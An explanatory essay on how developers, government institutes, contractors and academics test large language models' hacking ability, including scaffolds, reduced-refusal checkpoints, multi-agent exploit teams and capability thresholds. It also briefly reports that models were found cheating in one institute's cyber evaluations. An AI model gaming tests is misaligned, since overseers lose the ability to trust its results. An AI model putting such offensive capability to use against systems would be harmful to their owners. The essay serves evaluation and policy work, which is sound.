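# Do developers, government institutes and academics agree about AI models' hacking ability?

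## Who tests AI models for hacking ability, and how

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and run code, and they can use this skill to attack computers. A capable model can search a program for a vulnerability (a flaw in software), write an exploit (a working way to use the flaw) and move through a company's network with stolen passwords. Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Several kinds of organisation test each new model, because a model's hacking ability affects who should get it and with what safeguards. They often test the same model, and their published conclusions do not always match.

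On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general release. Anthropic explained in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risk verdicts at release, that the model could find and exploit zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and browsers. Only a small group of partners would therefore get it, for defensive work. Anthropic added in a footnote that its own safety policy did not require this restriction. Later that month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its tests of GPT-5.5, a new model from OpenAI. On 30 April the programmer Simon Willison read those tests as showing that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos, and pointed out that, unlike Mythos, it was generally available (Willison 2026). Two weeks later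 the security writer Bruce Schneier drew the same comparison in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, and also noted that GPT-5.5 was on general release (Schneier 2026).

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that some of the tests had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved during training and weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Many of the benchmarks in the comparison were also close to saturated, meaning leading models scored so near the achievable maximum that the scores could no longer distinguish between them. The commentators had therefore not misread the tests.

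### The testers

Developers have the most access to their models. They can test many checkpoints, including "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, and can spend heavily on a single question. OpenAI, for example, ran GPT-5.5 in multi-day searches for flaws in widely used software, including browsers. Developers publish scores and verdicts in system cards but usually keep their in-house tasks private. They also have conflicting incentives. A finding of dangerous ability can oblige a company to add costly safeguards or delay a release, but it also advertises a powerful product, and sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating for that sort of reason. Readers therefore cannot correct for these incentives by adjusting every developer's figures in the same direction.

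The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, had studied more than 30 AI systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Developers voluntarily give it access to models before release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied one checkpoint representative of the launch version and another that refused fewer cyber requests, since a model that refuses to attack scores zero regardless of its skill. UK AISI publishes blog posts and reports but withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot rerun them. It has no product to sell, but it depends on developers' goodwill for early access to their models, and because its purpose is to study dangers from AI, it has some incentive to conclude that they are worth studying.

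Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that the companies supply versions with reduced guardrails. CAISI publishes some of its work, such as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on a Chinese model, but its findings on GPT-5.5 appear as a few sentences in OpenAI's system card. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security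 Testing* records that CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Because the Commerce Department also promotes American industry, CAISI may have a conflict of interest when it evaluates foreign models.

Other American testing is less public. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for measuring models' hacking ability before release, which the White House reportedly completed by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, has a key role in the programme, but its deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit, as well as criticism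 for revealing little about how they test (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

University groups normally get only the public version of a model, with the developer's safeguards switched on. But they usually publish their benchmarks' tasks and scoring rules, and sometimes a leaderboard, so that anyone can check the results or test another model. Developers themselves run several of these benchmarks. Outside testers sometimes get more than the public version. The website of ExploitBench, a public benchmark, lists a score for the partners' version of Mythos Preview, which ordinary customers could not use. Academics want publishable findings, and a first demonstration of a dangerous ability is easier to publish than another failure to find one.

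Contractors fall between these groups. The best known is Irregular, a testing firm that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. It gets models early enough for its findings to appear in the system card on launch day. It also gives the same private tests to several companies' models, so it can compare them in a way that no developer can. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores on the firm's CyScenarioBench suite are comparable across labs. Irregular's weakness is that it works for firms whose models it grades, and much of what the public learns about its results comes from those firms' own documents.

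### The types of test

Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) are self-contained hacking puzzles. The model attacks a small target system and solves the puzzle when it retrieves a hidden string, the "flag". A computer can check the answer, so CTFs are easy to repeat. UK AISI sorts its own CTFs into four tiers, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Expert tasks typically require ten years of human experience. CTFs test one skill at a time, and the leading models now solve most of them. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm had written off public cyber benchmarks as "useless" by late 2025. Armadin sells a competing form of testing, but the developers' scores are consistent with his view.

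A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must complete a chain of many steps across several machines. OpenAI has 15 range scenarios. GPT-5.5 failed only one, which requires forging a trusted certificate, tampering with the system that translates names into network addresses, and then capturing traffic to steal a key. Ranges are closer to a real intrusion than puzzles are, but they often lack active defenders. The ones UK AISI used in spring 2026 had none, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

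Exploit tasks on real software vary greatly in what they count as success. CyberGym gives the model a description of one of 1,507 old vulnerabilities and asks for an input that crashes the program. ExploitGym, which has 898 vulnerabilities, gives no credit for a crash and requires arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. However, its testers turn off the standard protections. ExploitBench keeps the protections on for 41 flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and awards partial credit on a scale of 16 capabilities. A news story could fairly describe all of these as "exploiting real vulnerabilities". Some developers also have models look for unknown flaws. These searches are the most realistic tests, but their results are the hardest to express as a percentage because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find.

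Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people, rather than how well the model performs alone. One group attempts a task with the model and a comparison group attempts it without, and the difference in their results is the uplift. If the comparison group has the tools that attackers already use, the study measures marginal uplift, the relevant measure for deciding whether a release makes attacks easier. These studies need many participants and take time, so they are rarer than automated tests. Expert probing, in which specialists work with the model and record their judgement, is quicker but less rigorous. CAISI did this with GPT-5.5, switching to the reduced-refusal checkpoint whenever the launch version refused a request.

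### One test from start to finish

The main task in UK AISI's assessment of GPT-5.5 was "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. It built the simulated network around weaknesses common in real systems, such as unpatched software and reused passwords. A good score therefore shows that a model can exploit a series of known kinds of weakness over a long attack, but not whether it can discover new ones in well-maintained software.

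Testers run a model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model by itself only produces text; the scaffold runs the commands it writes and feeds back the output. Work on the scaffold and the instructions is called elicitation, and testers differ in how much of it they do. On a software engineering benchmark in late 2024, UK AISI found that the best outside scaffolds raised success rates by almost 40% over a minimal one.

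Testers must also set a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens on the range and 50 million on each of its harder CTFs, and scores were still rising when models hit those limits. For its long-run trend line, it allows only 2.5 million and uses a simple scaffold. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defends the low cap as necessary for comparing models across years, but acknowledges that it understates what they can do. UK AISI can therefore publish two quite different results for the same model, each correct for the budget used.

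GPT-5.5 then attempted the range ten times and reached the end once. UK AISI scores each attempt by how many of the 32 steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so even an automatic score needs to be checked against the record of what the model did.

Finally, testers decide how to describe the result. UK AISI judged that GPT-5.5's result "may indicate" an ability to attack small company networks on its own, if their security is weak and the attacker already has access. It noted that its ranges lack defensive tools and that GPT-5.5 had failed a separate range simulating an industrial control system. OpenAI included these findings in its system card but made its own judgment, rating the model's cyber ability "High", below "Critical", under its safety framework. It based this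 rating mainly on its private tests, in which GPT-5.5 had not produced a complete working attack on well-defended real software.

### Counting attempts

One success in ten attempts can count as a 10% success rate or as a solved task. The usual notation for the difference is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts; pass@1 is the average success of a single attempt. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent. It fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so

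pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3, that gives 30% for one attempt and about 97% for ten.

The formula fits real sets of tasks less well because p differs from task to task. On UK AISI's expert CTFs, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% at pass@1 and 90.5% at pass@5. If every task had been equally hard, the formula would put pass@5 above 99%. The gap means that the model failed a few tasks on nearly every attempt and solved others nearly every time. The two percentages, and the margin of error on the second, are consistent with a set of just 21 tasks, in which case a single task changes pass@5 by almost five points.

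The choice of k can change how capable a model appears. OpenAI marks a range scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so a scenario that the model solves only 5% of the time still has a 56% chance of being marked as passed. In Irregular's tests on CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 26%. Pass@k is the more relevant measure for an attacker who can retry easily without being detected, while pass@1 is more relevant if a failed attempt would alert the defenders and end the operation.

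### Three kinds of inconsistency

Published results for the same model can conflict when testers report different scores on the same test, draw different conclusions from similar scores, or answer different questions.

Disagreements are easiest to spot when sources report different scores on the same test. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts according to OpenAI's system card, and in three of ten according to UK AISI's May post. In that post, UK AISI attributed the rise in Mythos Preview's score to a newer checkpoint, but it did not explain the change in GPT-5.5's score. Chance alone could account for the change. A model with a steady success rate of 20% would complete the test at most once in about 38% of ten-attempt batches, and at least three times in about 32%.

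In the spring, commentators noticed that companies had reached different verdicts on models with similar scores. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, UK AISI described the model as able to attack small, weakly defended networks from a foothold inside. It later described GPT-5.5 in nearly the same words. Yet Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with added safeguards. Each company also had private evidence to weigh, and the two models differed more there. Anthropic had seen working zero-day exploits in major browsers, while OpenAI had looked for such exploits and found none. Companies can also differ over how much risk is acceptable, and further testing would not settle that.

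The GPT-5.5 system card reports two findings that seem to contradict each other but can both be right, because they answer different questions. Irregular assessed how much the model helps a person, and found that it gives "significant uplift" to a novice or moderately skilled attacker in tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. CAISI's experts compared the model with GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model that was already strong, and observed a "marginal increase" in capability.

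## Three questions a cyber verdict can answer

A verdict on a model's hacking ability can answer any of three questions. The first is about capability, or what the model can do under test. The second is about marginal uplift, or how much the model adds to the tools and skills attackers already have. The third is about operational risk, or how much harm is likely to follow, given the targets' defences, the model's safeguards, who has access and what attackers choose to do.

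Testers can move from one question to another within two sentences. In *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular cautions that its results measure the model's capability for "assisted offensive reasoning" and not how well it would work in real attacks. It then concludes that Muse Spark "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape". That conclusion is about risk, so it depends on what attackers can already do without the model as well as on benchmark scores. Irregular may well be right, since the model did worse when it had to plan across several parts of a network.

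### The evidence each question needs

To measure capability, testers need a version of the model that does not refuse, a good scaffold, a large token budget and tasks hard enough that the model fails some of them. A verified success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a tester who tried harder might have got a different result.

To measure uplift, the tester has to specify an attacker and a baseline. The best evidence is a controlled trial, such as the one Meta ran on its Llama 3 models in 2024, which found little uplift. The baseline changes over time. Anthropic's draft framework for judging jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic reasoned that a model that found the flaw before its public disclosure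 would have helped attackers a great deal, but that a model that found it today would not help them, because ordinary scanners and existing models can already find it.

Much of the evidence about risk comes from outside the laboratory, including how well real organisations defend themselves, how often people get past the model's safeguards, and how many attackers have the model and choose to use it. Threat intelligence and incident reports supply some of this evidence. But nobody can observe how much damage would have occurred without the model, so a verdict on risk is always partly an estimate.

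### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 hacking tasks and it solves 45, or 90%. By that measure, the model is very capable.

The developer then recruits professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, and students with no security training. Each person has a day to break into a simulated company network. Adding the model to ordinary tools raises the success rate from 80% to 84% among the professionals and from 5% to 45% among the students. The uplift is therefore 4 percentage points for experts and 40 for novices, and a press release could accurately report either figure alone.

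To estimate risk, the developer has to make assumptions about the world. Say that 50 expert and 1,000 novice attackers each make one serious attempt a year, and that real defences cut every success rate to a tenth of its level in the simulation. Without the model, attackers then succeed nine times a year. If a share *a* of them can get the model, the number of extra successes is

extra attacks per year = a × 0.1 × (50 × 0.04 + 1,000 × 0.40) = 40.2 × a.

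If the developer releases the model to everyone without safeguards, *a* is 1 and there are about 40 extra successful attacks a year. If it gives the model only to vetted defenders, and 1% of attackers get in through stolen accounts, there are about 0.4 a year, even though the model's capability is still 90%.

The risk figure is the most useful of these numbers to a policymaker, but it also depends the most on assumptions. If the model's success leads another 4,000 novices to try, general release results in about 229 successful attacks a year instead of 49. If a rival has released an equally good model, that model is already one of the attackers' tools, so the uplift and extra harm from the new release fall to roughly zero.

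### The developers' thresholds

Developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cyber, High and Critical. OpenAI must secure a model that reaches High before deploying it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical under the framework's existing definition. Later that month, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

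Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a single cyber threshold. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* combines a list of catastrophic outcomes with general levels called High and Critical.

Anthropic is the exception, because none of the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, is specific to hacking. They concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. This fits Anthropic's remark that its policy did not require it to hold back Mythos Preview. Anthropic does regard hacking as a catastrophic risk. In June 2026 it proposed legal duties for developers that cover offensive cyber operations. It covers hacking in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a California law and which sorts models' capabilities into tiers. The table below uses the wording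 of Anthropic's earlier policy, taken from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Question | Words that need judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against fairly well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Mainly capability, with some uplift | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
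| OpenAI: Critical | With tools but no human help, develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems; or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets | Capability | "many", "hardened", "novel" |
| Google: Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Uplift and risk | "sufficient", "high impact", "severe" |
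| Anthropic's earlier policy (replaced February 2026) | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits | Capability or uplift | "significantly", "sophisticated" |
| Meta: High | If deployed, contribute substantially to a scenario that leads to a listed catastrophic outcome | Uplift and risk | "substantially", "significant" |
| Meta: Critical | Contribute in the same way during further development; or, if deployed, make such a scenario possible when nothing else would, with no way to mitigate the risk | Uplift and risk | "substantially", "uniquely" |

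OpenAI's Critical threshold comes closest to testing capability alone, because it doesn't refer to what attackers can already do. The High threshold is less clear, since its mention of existing bottlenecks implies a comparison with the present, but both of OpenAI's examples are things a model does alone. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls High vague and argues that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers well before it automates their work. It also calls Critical extremely high, though OpenAI could no longer rule out that level less than sixteen months after publishing the framework.

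Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot reduce a model's measured uplift. But once a model reaches the threshold, Google may consider rival models when deciding whether to deploy it. It reasons that if another public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model probably adds little risk. Google also considers the scale of the deployment and the history of attempted misuse. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

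Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent. "Cyber 1" is a cheaper or easier attack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss. "Cyber 2" is the automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days in popular software, and "Cyber 3" is large-scale fraud. Cyber 2 covers only vulnerabilities that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find, on average. That month is the only number in any of the cyber definitions compared here. An outcome qualifies only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it today at the same scale and cost without general-purpose AI.

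Small changes in wording can move these thresholds a lot. In an earlier version, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, but a substantial contribution is now enough for High. Cyber 1 used to require compromising a company network protected by best practice. Now the target needs only the security typical of its kind, though Meta has added the condition about casualties or financial loss.

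Meta's published verdicts can also depend on the product. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* places that model in the "moderate or lower risk" band when deployed within Meta AI, the company's assistant, with safeguards carried over from an earlier model. This risk verdict would not apply if Meta released the model's weights, because users could then remove the safeguards.

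Even the capability thresholds leave much to judgment. If a model writes working exploits for two browsers and one operating system, two honest assessors could disagree about whether that counts as "many" critical systems, and so give the model different ratings. Numerical thresholds would leave less room for judgment, but few developers rely on them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent evaluator, singles out xAI and Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Benchmarks also become less useful as models saturate them.

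### Where the companies agree

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report describes an "emerging consensus" around two thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out an entire attack without human intervention. The Forum adds that nearly every member treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as an important marker, and several refer specifically to well-protected targets.

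The members agree less closely than this suggests. The Forum reproduces the thresholds of six companies, and only Amazon's and Microsoft's specify the attacker's skill. OpenAI's two thresholds do not mention novices. The members seem to agree more about which dangers matter than about where to set the thresholds, and the Forum acknowledges that they have no common definition of "significant" uplift or of security "best practice". The list is also out of date, because Anthropic replaced its policy eleven days after the Forum published the list.

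The Forum's members agree that no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. They recommend looking at several abilities together, including planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining further privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. For each ability, the question is whether the model does significantly better than other available resources, which is a question about uplift. The Forum does not specify how much evidence is enough.

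It also points out that the frameworks concentrate on novices and generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, such as hacking groups that work for governments. Experts may gain less from a model, as in the invented example, but four extra percentage points for a group that can shut down a power grid could matter more than forty for a group that steals passwords. Microsoft's framework is a partial exception because its highest level covers help to expert attackers against hardened targets.

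### Getting from test scores to harm

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Google DeepMind researchers Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) propose one way to connect the questions. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attacks. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take specialists months. If a model does most of that work, zero-days become affordable for attackers who could never have paid for them before.

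The researchers first assemble a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. They chose seven types, including phishing and denial of service, based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks. They then divide each attack into phases, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage, and look for bottlenecks where attackers need a lot of time, labour or expertise, or struggle to repeat the attack on many targets. Next they design tests for those bottlenecks. Finally they run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much the model reduces the resources an attacker needs. They can give more weight to common or critical attacks.

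This is a better guide to uplift than a general hacking score because it distinguishes help that attackers need from help they can easily do without. A model that writes phishing emails ten times faster changes little if the attacker's main difficulty is staying hidden once inside the network. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests covered too little of such work, including avoiding detection and keeping access to a compromised machine.

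In the first trial of the method, the researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges. It solved 12: both trivial challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor significantly assist with a high-impact one. The headline results are success rates, which measure capability. To show how much cost the model saves, as the method was designed to do, the researchers would also have needed to know what the same tasks cost a person without it. They also limited the model to 30 commands per attempt, so its failures are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could get from it.

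*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works in the opposite direction, from risk down to tests. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and is common in aviation and nuclear power. The paper, by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now UK AISI, provides a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous.

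The argument starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides this into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", a technical person without hacking expertise, uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Testing that directly would be unethical, so the developer substitutes CTFs that require similar skills and measures how well people at different levels do on them without the model. The developer then tests the model, either alone or with a person using it. If the non-expert with the model still does worse than a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up, the developer can claim that the model does not turn non-experts into more dangerous attackers. The template concentrates on the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that cannot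 help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The template lists "defeaters", the ways each step can fail. The CTFs may be poor substitutes for real attacks. Testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, or a government's hackers may have private data that makes the model more capable. Writing these down lets critics identify the exact step they reject. Two experts who agree about a model's CTF score may find that they disagree only about whether the score predicts the model's ability to attack power stations.

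Goemans and colleagues deliberately did not define "unacceptable" risk with a number. They argue that nobody could calculate one reliably, and that attaching one to test results would suggest a rigour that did not exist. This is a fair defence of vague thresholds, but it leaves the decision to whoever interprets them.

The template is also much less useful now for the leading models. It supports a conclusion of low risk only when a model does badly, and a model that can finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network is clearly past the apprentice stage. The developer of such a model needs a different safety case, based on safeguards and restricted access.

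### Choosing the comfortable question

Someone suspicious of AI companies might object that these distinctions mostly help them. A developer whose model solves 90% of hacking tasks can say that it adds little to what experts can already do, that access to it is controlled, or that a rival's model is just as good. These claims may all be true. Developers also choose many of the tests, and Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on.

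The choice of baseline is probably the most worrying case. If every developer compares its new model with the best one already available, ten releases could each raise novices' success rate by four points, forty in total, without any developer having to report a large uplift. Google avoids this when it measures uplift, because its baseline is a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether to deploy a model, rivals' models can still make the release look harmless.

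Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. It used to commit to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now puts more weight on the total risk from all developers, arguing that if one careful company paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That may be correct, but any company with a dangerous model would find the argument convenient.

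But capability alone is a poor guide to harm. The invented model's 90% score was compatible with 40 extra attacks a year or with 0.4, depending on who could use it. A regulator who looked only at the score would treat a model available to a few defenders the same as one anyone could download. The score would also be of little use to defenders because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, an organisation cannot tell from a high score on a hacking puzzle which of its defences to strengthen.

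This reply justifies asking about uplift and risk, but not leaving out capability. If a developer reports that its model is highly capable but argues that access controls keep the risk low, outsiders can examine those controls and object when the developer loosens them. They cannot tell what the verdict depends on if the developer reports only that the risk is low. Risk verdicts also go out of date sooner. A capability score stays valid until someone finds a better way to use the model, whereas the estimate of 0.4 extra attacks a year would be wrong as soon as the developer opened access to everyone or a thief copied the model's weights.

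## The 2024 academic claims of autonomous exploitation

In the first half of 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three papers reporting that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could hack without human help, first on websites they had set up themselves and then on real software. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so these results are out of date. But security professionals disputed them at the time, and the same group later built a public benchmark that settles part of the dispute. The claims also contrasted with Meta's 2024 finding that its Llama 3 models gave attackers little uplift.

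### Three papers in five months

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a web browser, a command line, a way to run Python code and six public documents about web hacking. They set up test websites with 15 vulnerabilities and told the agent (their word for a model in a scaffold) to hack each site, without saying which vulnerability it had. One vulnerability allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form meant for ordinary text. The agent had five attempts at each vulnerability, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt. It succeeded at least once on 11 of the 15 (73.3%), and 42.7% of its attempts succeeded overall. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, exploited one, and eight open-weight models exploited none.

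Much of GPT-4's success depended on the scaffold. When the researchers removed the documents and detailed instructions, its success rate fell to 13%. They also tested the full agent on about 50 real websites, picking old ones that seemed unmaintained. It found one vulnerability, on a site that held no personal information.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) followed in April. A one-day is a vulnerability that is already public but that some users have not yet patched. The group took 14 from the CVE database, which gives each vulnerability a number and a short description, and added a known attack on online shops. The scaffold was a single agent with only 91 lines of code, and it had a browser, a command line, a code interpreter and web search. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 targets (86.7%) when given five attempts at each, and its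 average success rate per attempt was 40%. GPT-3.5, the eight open-weight models and two free vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities when given their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. That is probably right, but their figures suggest that the descriptions helped GPT-4 exploit the flaws as well as find them. Without the descriptions, it identified the correct vulnerability in five cases but exploited only one of those five. With them, it failed on only two targets in total, so it must have exploited at least two of the other four.

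The researchers also noticed that an agent working without a description tended to settle on one type of attack and never switch. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues therefore divided the work among several agents. A planning agent explored the website, a manager decided which specialists to send, and six specialists carried out the attacks. All the agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. The paper's text gives 15 targets, but its tables list only 14. In five attempts, the team of agents exploited 53% of the targets at least once, compared with about 20% for a single agent without the descriptions. The team's average success rate per attempt was 33.3%, but that figure is uncertain because the researchers used an average of 18% to calculate costs in a later version of the paper.

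Every vulnerability in the tables had a public CVE entry, so these were not zero-days in the usual sense. The group used the term for flaws unknown to whoever runs the system. It simulated them by choosing vulnerabilities published after GPT-4 Turbo's training cutoff and withholding the descriptions. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on another hacking agent, calls them "so-called" zero-days for this reason.

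| | Websites (February) | One-days (April) | Zero-days (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Scaffold | One agent with hacking documents | One agent with web search | Planner, manager and six specialists |
| Targets | 15 flaws in test websites | 15 flaws in real software | 15 flaws in real web software |
| Description of the flaw | No | Yes | No |
| Attempts per target | 5 | 5 | 5 |
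| Solved at least once | 73.3% | 86.7% (7% without the description) | 53% |
| Average per attempt | 42.7% | 40% | 33.3% |

The success rate depended heavily on the choice of targets. A single GPT-4 agent with no description of the flaw succeeded on 73% of the group's own test sites in February and on 7% of the real vulnerabilities in April. By April the researchers were calling the earlier targets "toy websites".

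### Rohlf's objections

Chris Rohlf (2024) reviewed the first paper within days, in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. Rohlf, who had once tested the security of web applications, complained that the researchers had not compared GPT-4 with the tools that testers already used. One of these, the free program sqlmap, had long automated the kind of database attack that the paper presented as complex. He was also unimpressed that GPT-4 had found only one harmless bug in 50 neglected websites.

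Rohlf was more critical of the one-day paper. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he pointed out that 15 vulnerabilities is a very small sample when thousands of new CVEs appear every year. He also thought the results were misleading because the researchers had chosen vulnerabilities they could easily reproduce.

Rohlf's most serious objection was that the agent could search the web, so it had probably found public exploits and adapted them. He found such exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, most of them only a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to each one. In one case the whole exploit seemed to consist of requesting a web address and reading a leaked key in the reply. Adapting public exploits would make GPT-4 an "intelligent scanner and crawler", which he considered useful but well short of a system that works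 out exploits for itself. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only a CVE description, it failed because the description left out a technical detail that the public exploits included.

Nobody outside the group could check which explanation was right, because the researchers had published neither their prompts nor their code. In February, Fang and colleagues had argued that security researchers often describe an attack only in outline to give defenders time to respond, and that the risks of a full release outweighed the benefits. They offered the details to other researchers on request. In April, they added that they had shown OpenAI their findings before publication and that OpenAI had asked them not to release the prompts. They later kept the code and prompts for the team of agents private for the same reason. OpenAI had an obvious safety motive, but its request also made it harder for outsiders to examine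 a claim about its product.

Rohlf found the secrecy strange because the attacks were not new and criminals probably had similar tools already. A lack of public details had also been a problem for the Illinois group. Researchers at Google DeepMind had reported much weaker hacking results at about the same time. Fang and colleagues guessed that the prompts explained the difference, but wrote that they could not tell because the details of DeepMind's agent had not been published.

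### Which objections the evidence can settle

Rohlf was right that the sample was small, but it was large enough to show that GPT-4 did better with the vulnerability descriptions than without them. If the 15 one-days had been a random sample, the 13 successes with the description would be compatible with a true success rate of about 62% to 96%, and the single success without it would be compatible with a rate of about 1% to 30%. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The bigger problem is that the sample was not random, because the researchers could test only open-source software that they could get running. GPT-4 might have done worse on other targets.

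The published results cannot settle the objection about web search. A CVE description names the software and the type of flaw, which is what an agent would need to look up a ready-made exploit. Without the description, GPT-4's score could have fallen to 7% because the agent had no explanation of the flaw to work from, or because it had no search terms for finding an exploit. The group would have needed to test the agent with the description but without web search to tell which. Rohlf's attempt was close to this test, but it is weak evidence because he describes only one failure and does not mention giving GPT-4 any tools.

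The other models had the same descriptions and search tool but exploited nothing, which counts somewhat in GPT-4's favour. Even if GPT-4 was adapting public exploits, it did something the other models could not.

The June paper is better evidence that GPT-4 could write exploits itself. Fang and colleagues checked by hand that the agents did not look up the vulnerabilities, and the agents still exploited 53% of them. But the researchers again chose the targets themselves and included only vulnerabilities they could reproduce, so these too may have been unusually easy.

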